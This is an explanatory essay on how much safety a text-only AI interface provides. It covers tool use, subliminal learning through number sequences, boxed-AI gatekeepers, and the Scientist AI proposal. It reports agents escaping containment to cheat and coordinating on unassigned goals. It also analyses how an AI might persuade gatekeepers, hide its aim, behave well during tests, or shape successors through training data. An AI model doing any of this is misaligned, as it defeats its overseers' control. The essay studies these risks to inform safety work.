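A model that uses tools still only produces text, but that text can go to a program instead of a person. If the text is in the right format and the program's rules allow the action, the program carries it out, whereas a person could think about the suggestion, ignore it or ask somebody else.

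Grocery shopping is a harmless example. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* describes a 2023 OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT found a recipe, put together an Instacart order for the ingredients and sent the user to the shop's site to check out. The model could make a mistake in such an order, such as listing 11 onions for a lentil soup that needs one.

With a text-only interface, the user reads "11 onions" in a list of ingredients. They will probably find this odd and buy one. If they miss the mistake, they could still notice it in the shop.

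With a plugin, the model writes a line that names the shop's ordering function, the item "onion" and the quantity 11. The shop's software checks that the shop stocks onions and that 11 is a valid quantity, then adds them to the basket. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user would still see the basket before paying. If the user has also allowed an agent to pay, nobody may have reason to question the quantity until someone unpacks the delivery.

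In the last version, nobody believed that the soup needed 11 onions. The mistake cost money without changing anyone's mind, so it doesn't count as persuasion even in the broad sense. The user did choose to trust the agent with the shopping, but did so before the model wrote the line.

Sending an AI's output to a program is in some ways safer than sending it to a person, because pity and flattery don't affect a program. If a shopping account has a limit of £30, the software will reject an order for £300 however persuasive the model's output is. But the person who set the limit may not have foreseen every bad order, and an unwanted order for 11 onions would go through because it costs much less than £30. Safety then depends on which commands the program accepts, and has little to do with how persuasive the AI is.

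Developers can also restore the human decision. In its announcement of function calling, which Tencent Cloud carries in Chinese translation, OpenAI advised developers to ask users for confirmation before a program sends an email, posts something online or buys anything. This works well for an occasional purchase. But if an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and each takes a minute to check, the user would need three hours and 20 minutes to supervise one hour of work, and would have been quicker doing some of it alone. Most people will probably check only the actions that seem important, or give permission in advance. Even when they check, they often have to rely on the agent's own summary of what it is about to do.

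OpenAI reported early on that its own testers had found plugins could take harmful actions, such as sending fraudulent emails, if released without safeguards.

### Numbers that change a model's preferences

Software also acts on a model's text when developers use that text to train other models. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

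Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment.

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. They give the teacher short lists of numbers and ask it to continue them.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining replies. The student starts out as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about cats.
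5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher and asked each student 50 versions of the question, 20 times each. A student said "cat" 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its internal settings, and 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on to the model. Such add-ons are common because they take few resources to train, and the usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

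Nobody has fully explained the effect. The instruction to love cats presumably changes the numbers the teacher produces very slightly. Feng and colleagues suggest that liking cats is a simple change that helps the student match those numbers. A restricted form of training favours simple changes, whereas a student with more freedom can memorise the numbers. This would also explain why more data strengthened the effect. With 500,000 sequences, memorising became harder, and even students whose settings were all free to change acquired a strong preference for cats.

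The last result corrects an earlier one. Nief and colleagues had found that the effect disappeared when training could adjust the whole model, and concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA. They had used 10,000 sequences, which seems to have been too few.

Their other main finding was that the effect is fragile. In one test, they trained a student to prefer wolves under a standard opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. When the same instruction came before the question about animals, 97.9% of its answers mentioned a wolf. Without any instruction, 13.0% did, not far above the 8.9% before training. When the instruction identified the student as Qwen, the model's real name, only 0.9% did.

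The effect also varies between models. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that the standard method clearly passed on a preference in only one of the four models tested. It failed altogether with a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. Dubiński and colleagues reported in October 2026 that some learned abilities can also pass between models, but it remains unclear how far this extends to complicated behaviour. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different ones.

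Text that looks innocent can still contain clues. In a related experiment, the teacher answered ordinary questions instead of continuing lists of numbers, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to reveal its preference. Later work found that subtle hints remained, and that people and language models could often spot them. Lists of numbers seem to contain no comparable hints that a reader could find.

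Long and Paulo changed which animal a model named as its favourite without using a teacher. They took lists of truly random numbers and calculated how training on each number would push the model towards or away from a chosen animal, such as the elephant. They then trained the model on the same lists, skipping some of the numbers that pushed it away from that animal. The results are preliminary, and the numbers that worked best differed between models and even between copies of one model that had gone through the same training in a different order. A careful reader would find no message about elephants in the numbers, because their effect depends on the model that trains on them.

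These experiments challenge the persuasion claim. A person could read all 25,800 number sequences before approving them as training data, and the sequences would still change the student in ways the person couldn't foresee from reading them. The teacher doesn't have to convince the person of anything, because someone who wants number sequences to train on already has a use for them.

The experiments don't show that a model has done this for its own purposes. The researchers gave the teacher its harmless fondness for cats and arranged the training themselves. A model that wanted to influence its successors this way would need its developers to train them on its text, but that condition may be easy to meet because developers already train models on other models' text routinely.

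### Are these still text-only systems?

The persuasion claim covers only text-only systems, so its defenders can set most of this history aside.

The text-only condition excludes plugins, function calling and agents, so it would be unfair to count any of them, including the case of the 11 unwanted onions, as a counterexample. Strictly speaking, it also excludes a chatbot that searches the web, because a program carries out the searches. But that is a poor reason to set aside the wrong voting deadlines. The search tool may have led the chatbot to a bad page, but the voter was misled by reading a sentence that a chatbot with no tools could also have written.

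The defence doesn't work for text that a person passes on to a program. Suppose someone asks a chatbot without tools for a short program to rename their holiday photos, copies the answer and runs it without understanding it. The chatbot's interface was text-only. If the program deletes the photos, the owner has relied on the chatbot, but it didn't have to persuade them, since they already wanted to run the program. People used ChatGPT this way before it had plugins.

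Subliminal learning can work in the same way. The teacher model in these experiments needs no tools. It writes numbers, which a person can read, copy into a file and use to start the training. If defenders of the claim say that a system stops being text-only once anyone feeds its output to a program, the same chatbot could be text-only for one user and not for the next, and nobody could tell in advance whether the claim applied to it.

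The defence also doesn't help with the original question of how an AI would get out of its box. ChatGPT had a text-only interface until its developer gave it tools, and nobody had to be persuaded to do that. The persuasion claim covers the model's release from the text-only interface, though not what it does with the tools afterwards. If release could lead to harm, as everyone in the debate about boxed AI assumed, then a text-only system can be released by being useful to people who want it to do more.

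## Estimating how much safety the text-only interface bought

A text-only interface makes a system safer only if the same system would do more harm with tools. By late 2026 there was some evidence of what AI can do when no person has to act on its output. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated to pursue goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. A text-only chatbot could have proposed the same steps, but a person would have had to carry them out.

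The reader therefore acts as a filter. Suppose an AI with tools would carry out 100 harmful acts, and readers of a text-only version would carry out 10 of them on its behalf. The text-only interface would then prevent 90 of the acts, but it would prevent only 10 if readers carried out 90. Much of the disagreement about the interface is about how well readers filter out harmful acts.

### Reasons to think it bought a great deal

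Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argued in 2023 that language models could not destroy humanity. He considered ways humanity might end, including nuclear war, biological weapons and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. For a chatbot to start a nuclear war, for example, someone with the launch codes would have to ask it whether to launch and then do as it said. A chatbot could probably teach terrorists to make a weapon, but Smith thought a determined search of the literature would turn up the same methods.

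Smith accepted that it was "technically possible" for a chatbot to talk people into destroying themselves. But he argued that cults, despots and social media already talk people into terrible things. If one more bad influence is enough to cause a catastrophe, he said, then a catastrophe will happen sooner or later even without chatbots, and the remedy is to guard dangerous weapons better rather than to slow down AI.

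This argument leaves out timing. Suppose existing bad influences would cause a catastrophe once in 100 years on average. An AI that made such events ten times as frequent would cut the average wait to ten years, leaving much less time to improve the safeguards. The comparison with searching the literature is also less convincing now, at least for written work, because novices with 2025 models did far better on biology tests than novices with only the internet. Finally, Smith was writing about extinction, and a system that can't end humanity may still cause a poisoning or a bank run.

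By February 2026 Smith was much more pessimistic, writing in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) that humanity's destiny was now mostly out of its hands. When readers asked what had changed his mind, he first blamed a bad mood in his reply, *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), but he subtitled it "Things have gotten scarier since 2023". This doesn't refute the earlier argument, which was about chatbots that only talk, because many of the systems he was worrying about in 2026 could do much more.

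Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, valued the interface for a different reason, which is that outside auditors might be able to check whether a company is keeping to it. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, he responds to the objection that oracles are pointless because companies will always want to build agents, which are faster and more useful. Byrnes replies that the world will eventually have to agree on some limit, whatever kind of AI it builds, and suggests allowing the most capable systems only to display output on a screen. This rule is simple, and it would be much easier to check than a rule that agents must have only a small impact on the world.

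Byrnes also hoped that an oracle would be harder than an agent to make dangerous. A rogue employee might only have to tweak an agent so that it stopped asking for permission, but an oracle would take more work. His argument assumes that the oracle's answers are already honest and free of manipulation, so it gives no reason to think that readers can protect themselves from a dishonest system. The rule he proposes mainly protects against people who would let an AI act unchecked.

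A commenter objected that people technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and the history of chat models mostly supports this. Developers gave the models tools because customers wanted those tools, and Willison connected ChatGPT to his own software in only a day. Byrnes had guessed that the technical barrier was "probably not that high". In 2022 he added a note saying that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

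### Scientist AI and the people who use it

The Scientist AI proposal also restricts what a system can do, but it relies more on the system having no goals. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A system's affordances are the actions available to it, and a text-only interface leaves it with very few. The paper proposes limiting both affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible.

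*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which set out the proposal in 2025, explains why limiting affordances isn't enough. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. An AI in a sealed computer still has some, because it can talk to its operators. Bengio and colleagues say that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas they hope to train a system that never develops preferences.

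*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, describes one way the system is meant to avoid picking up goals from human writing. It is trained to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If the training data include a novel in which a machine pleads for freedom, the system should learn that a novelist wrote the plea, and should not start pleading for freedom itself.

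Even if a Scientist AI has no goals of its own, a user could supply one. *Superintelligent Agents* warns that someone could ask it how to achieve some aim, carry out the suggested step, report what happened and ask what to do next. Together, the person and the AI would behave like an agent. A text-only interface would limit them to the speed at which the person can work, but the AI wouldn't need to persuade the person.

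*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, calls the plan "not doable" and suggests that enough intelligence can easily lead to the other two parts of agency, affordances and goals. This is plausible for affordances, because people tend to give useful systems more to do. It is less obvious for goals, since knowing how to do something is different from trying to do it. Bengio and colleagues try to keep knowing and trying separate with a mathematical argument, but it depends on assumptions that they have yet to test on a complete system.

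In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero will start with a guardrail, which estimates the chance that another AI system's action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. The guardrail can act on an estimate without a person reading it first, so the human reader offers little protection in this use, and safety depends on whether the estimates are accurate.

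### Systems far more capable than their readers

Others expect the interface to offer little protection against a system much more capable than the people reading its output. *Superintelligent Agents* compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult getting a child to act against the child's own interests. The adult knows more, reasons better and may ignore ethical limits that the child takes for granted. It also points out that AI systems beat the best Go players with strategies the players had never imagined. An AI might likewise discover forms of manipulation that people have no defences against.

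Such a system might not need to influence many people. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, influencing the leader is enough, because the leader can give orders to everyone else. *Superintelligent Agents* gives the example of an AI that offers a dictator technological or political advantages in return for actions that serve the AI's goals.

The comparison with Go is imperfect. A Go program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but self-play can't teach an AI what a real gatekeeper will do. The AI might practise on the users of a public chatbot instead. A popular chatbot has far more conversations to learn from than the Science study used to train its model to pick persuasive replies.

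The persuasion experiments also haven't found a gap close to the one between an adult and a child. The models beat expert debaters, but their lead disappeared when researchers limited them to roughly human length and speed. An adult doesn't have to talk faster than a child to be more persuasive. If a future system had that kind of advantage, limiting its speed would probably help much less than it did in the experiment.

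When an AI system is much more capable than its reader, this probably weakens the reader's ability to check its answers more than the reader's ability to refuse its requests. For example, a child who has learned never to open the front door to strangers can follow that rule however clever the stranger is, but has almost no way to tell whether an adult is giving the right dose of medicine.

### Delay and visibility

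Even if readers can't stop a very capable system, having to work through them may slow it down and leave evidence. Smith made a similar point in a 2023 post. He argued that destroying humanity would have to be among the first bad things a rogue chatbot asked for, because if it began by telling people to cut off a leg or bet all their money on one company's shares, organisations would hear about it and be on their guard.

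*Superintelligent Agents* partly agrees, noting that some people are harder to persuade than others, so each attempt risks revealing part of the plan. But an AI could first spend a long time earning someone's trust. Or it might only nudge someone already choosing between two actions towards the one that suits it. Such a nudge would be hard to trace, and the person might never realise there was anything to report.

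How easy an attempt is to spot depends on how it would cause harm. A plea for release is easy to recognise, and operators can log every word. But a false voting deadline looks like an ordinary mistake, even to someone reading the log. The DeepMind experiments suggest that ordinary advocacy can also change people's minds without manipulative wording that a reviewer could spot.

Delay is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. ChatGPT's text-only period lasted less than four months, which was too short to develop much protection against what came next. A company that kept a new model text-only for a year, and studied its conversations during that time, would get more safety from the same restriction.

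### A simple estimate

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see what these positions disagree about. The inputs below are illustrative numbers chosen to be easy to work with, not measurements of how people respond to dangerous requests.

With one reader, the risk is the chance that this reader complies. If a gatekeeper has a 1% chance of releasing a boxed AI, the risk of release is 1%. But this must cover the whole time that the gatekeeper spends with the AI. A gatekeeper with only a 0.1% chance of giving in on any one day has a much larger chance of doing so at some point in 1,000 working days, which is about four years:

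1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This assumes the daily chance stays the same. It might fall as the gatekeeper gets used to refusing, or rise as they grow fond of the AI.

With many readers, the expected number of harmful acts is

number of conversations × added chance of a harmful act per conversation.

If each conversation adds a 1 in 100,000 chance that the reader commits a harmful act, a million conversations would lead to ten such acts on average. This estimate allows for Smith's point about other bad influences because it leaves out people who would have done the same thing without the chatbot. A system that moves only one reader in 100,000 could still do serious harm if it had enough readers.

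Operators can also require several people to approve an action. Suppose each of three people has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly approve is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If whatever misleads one always misleads the others, the chance is 1 in 10, and the second and third approvals don't reduce the risk.

| Situation | Illustrative inputs | Result |
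|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper, one decision | 1% chance of complying | 1% risk |
| One gatekeeper, 1,000 days | 0.1% chance each day | 63% risk |
| Many readers | 1,000,000 conversations, 1 in 100,000 each | 10 acts on average |
| Three approvals, independent mistakes | 10% chance each | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three approvals, shared mistakes | 10% chance each | 1 in 10 |

Real approvals would probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that all three people base their decision on the same misleading summary, and that they otherwise decide independently. If each person's overall chance of a mistake is still 10% in both situations, the risk is

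0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109,

or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the risk with fully independent mistakes. Three people who all read the same AI's explanation are therefore a much weaker safeguard than they seem. Operators would do better to have at least one of them work from other sources.

The same kind of arithmetic shows when visibility helps. Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous request to one reader after another. Each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of complying and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, and the operators switch the system off at the first report. A report is 100 times as likely as compliance, so the chance that anyone complies before the first report is 1 in 101. But if a million conversations happen on the same day and the operators need a day to respond, ten people on average will have complied before the system is switched off.

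### What the experiments can and can't supply

The experiments supply some of these inputs for acts that require little of people. In the petition study, a persuasive conversation led to about one extra signature for every five people. At that rate, a million conversations would produce around 200,000 signatures, compared with the ten harmful acts in the illustration. The rate for a given dangerous act could be between these two, or well below both, because no published experiment seems to show how quickly an AI's influence falls as the act requires more of people.

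| Input | What experiments have covered | What nobody seems to have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Signing a petition, giving up small sums | Acts that are dangerous, forbidden or very costly |
| The reader | Mostly paid volunteers | Trained gatekeepers who expect manipulation from a real AI |
| Length of contact | Mostly conversations of 7 to 15 minutes, and one hidden campaign of eight weeks | Many months of open contact with the same system |
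| How long the effect lasts | About a seventh of the effect on opinions left after ten months | Whether regular conversations would keep it up |
| The system's aim | Aims that researchers gave it | An aim of its own that it hides from its operators |

This fading would hinder a plan that needs people to keep helping for ten months, but not one that needs a single irreversible act. The daily chance in the earlier calculation also depends on whether influence fades overnight or builds up, and a single short conversation isn't enough to tell which happens.

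The estimates could be too high or too low for a system that pursues its own aim. Such a system might choose when to try, approach only the readers it was most likely to persuade, and behave well during tests, whereas the models in the experiments had to try to persuade whoever they were given. But a system that has to hide its aim from its operators can't argue for it as openly as those models did.

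Larger experiments of the same kind would not settle the question, because even a very small chance of harm matters for a public chatbot. Suppose all 76,977 people in the Science study had talked to a model that asked them to do something harmful, and nobody had done it. At the 95% confidence level, the true chance could still be as high as about 1 in 26,000, or 39 harmful acts per million conversations.

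### How the answer changes from case to case

A text-only interface probably adds the most safety when a boxed AI has one well-trained gatekeeper. There are few conversations, releasing the AI is obviously a serious act, and the gatekeeper can refuse without understanding anything the AI writes. Against models like those in the 2026 experiments, this arrangement might remove most of the risk that comes from a system's own aims. It would offer less protection over several years, or if the gatekeeper already thought the AI deserved to be free.

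A public chatbot, by contrast, has many readers, including some who are lonely, angry, ill or already planning to hurt someone. An average taken from volunteers is a poor guide to how these people would respond. Suppose 999,000 of a million readers would never comply and the other 1,000 each have a 1% chance of doing so. The average is again 1 in 100,000, with ten expected acts. But all the acts would come from the 0.1% of readers who might comply, and a trial with a few hundred participants might not include any of them.

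How much safety the text-only interface adds can also depend on how harmful the act looks to the reader, even with the same chatbot. When a harmful act looks ordinary, as withdrawing savings does, the reader has much less reason to refuse, and the interface prevents harm mainly if the reader notices a mistake.

Readers can notice an error only if they can check the answer. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100,000 people ask a chatbot for advice and 1% of the answers contain an error that would hurt anyone who followed the advice. If nobody checks, 1,000 people are at risk. If 90% check and always catch the error, 100 are at risk. If only 5% check because the answers look normal, 950 are still at risk.

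A system's ability matters least when its answers are much easier to check than to produce, as with a formal proof. An engineer can also test a small machine in a safe place before building a larger one. But there is no comparable test for advice on how to govern a country over the next 20 years. If the system understands the subject far better than its readers do, they may have to choose between trusting it and ignoring it, and a text-only interface doesn't help them choose.
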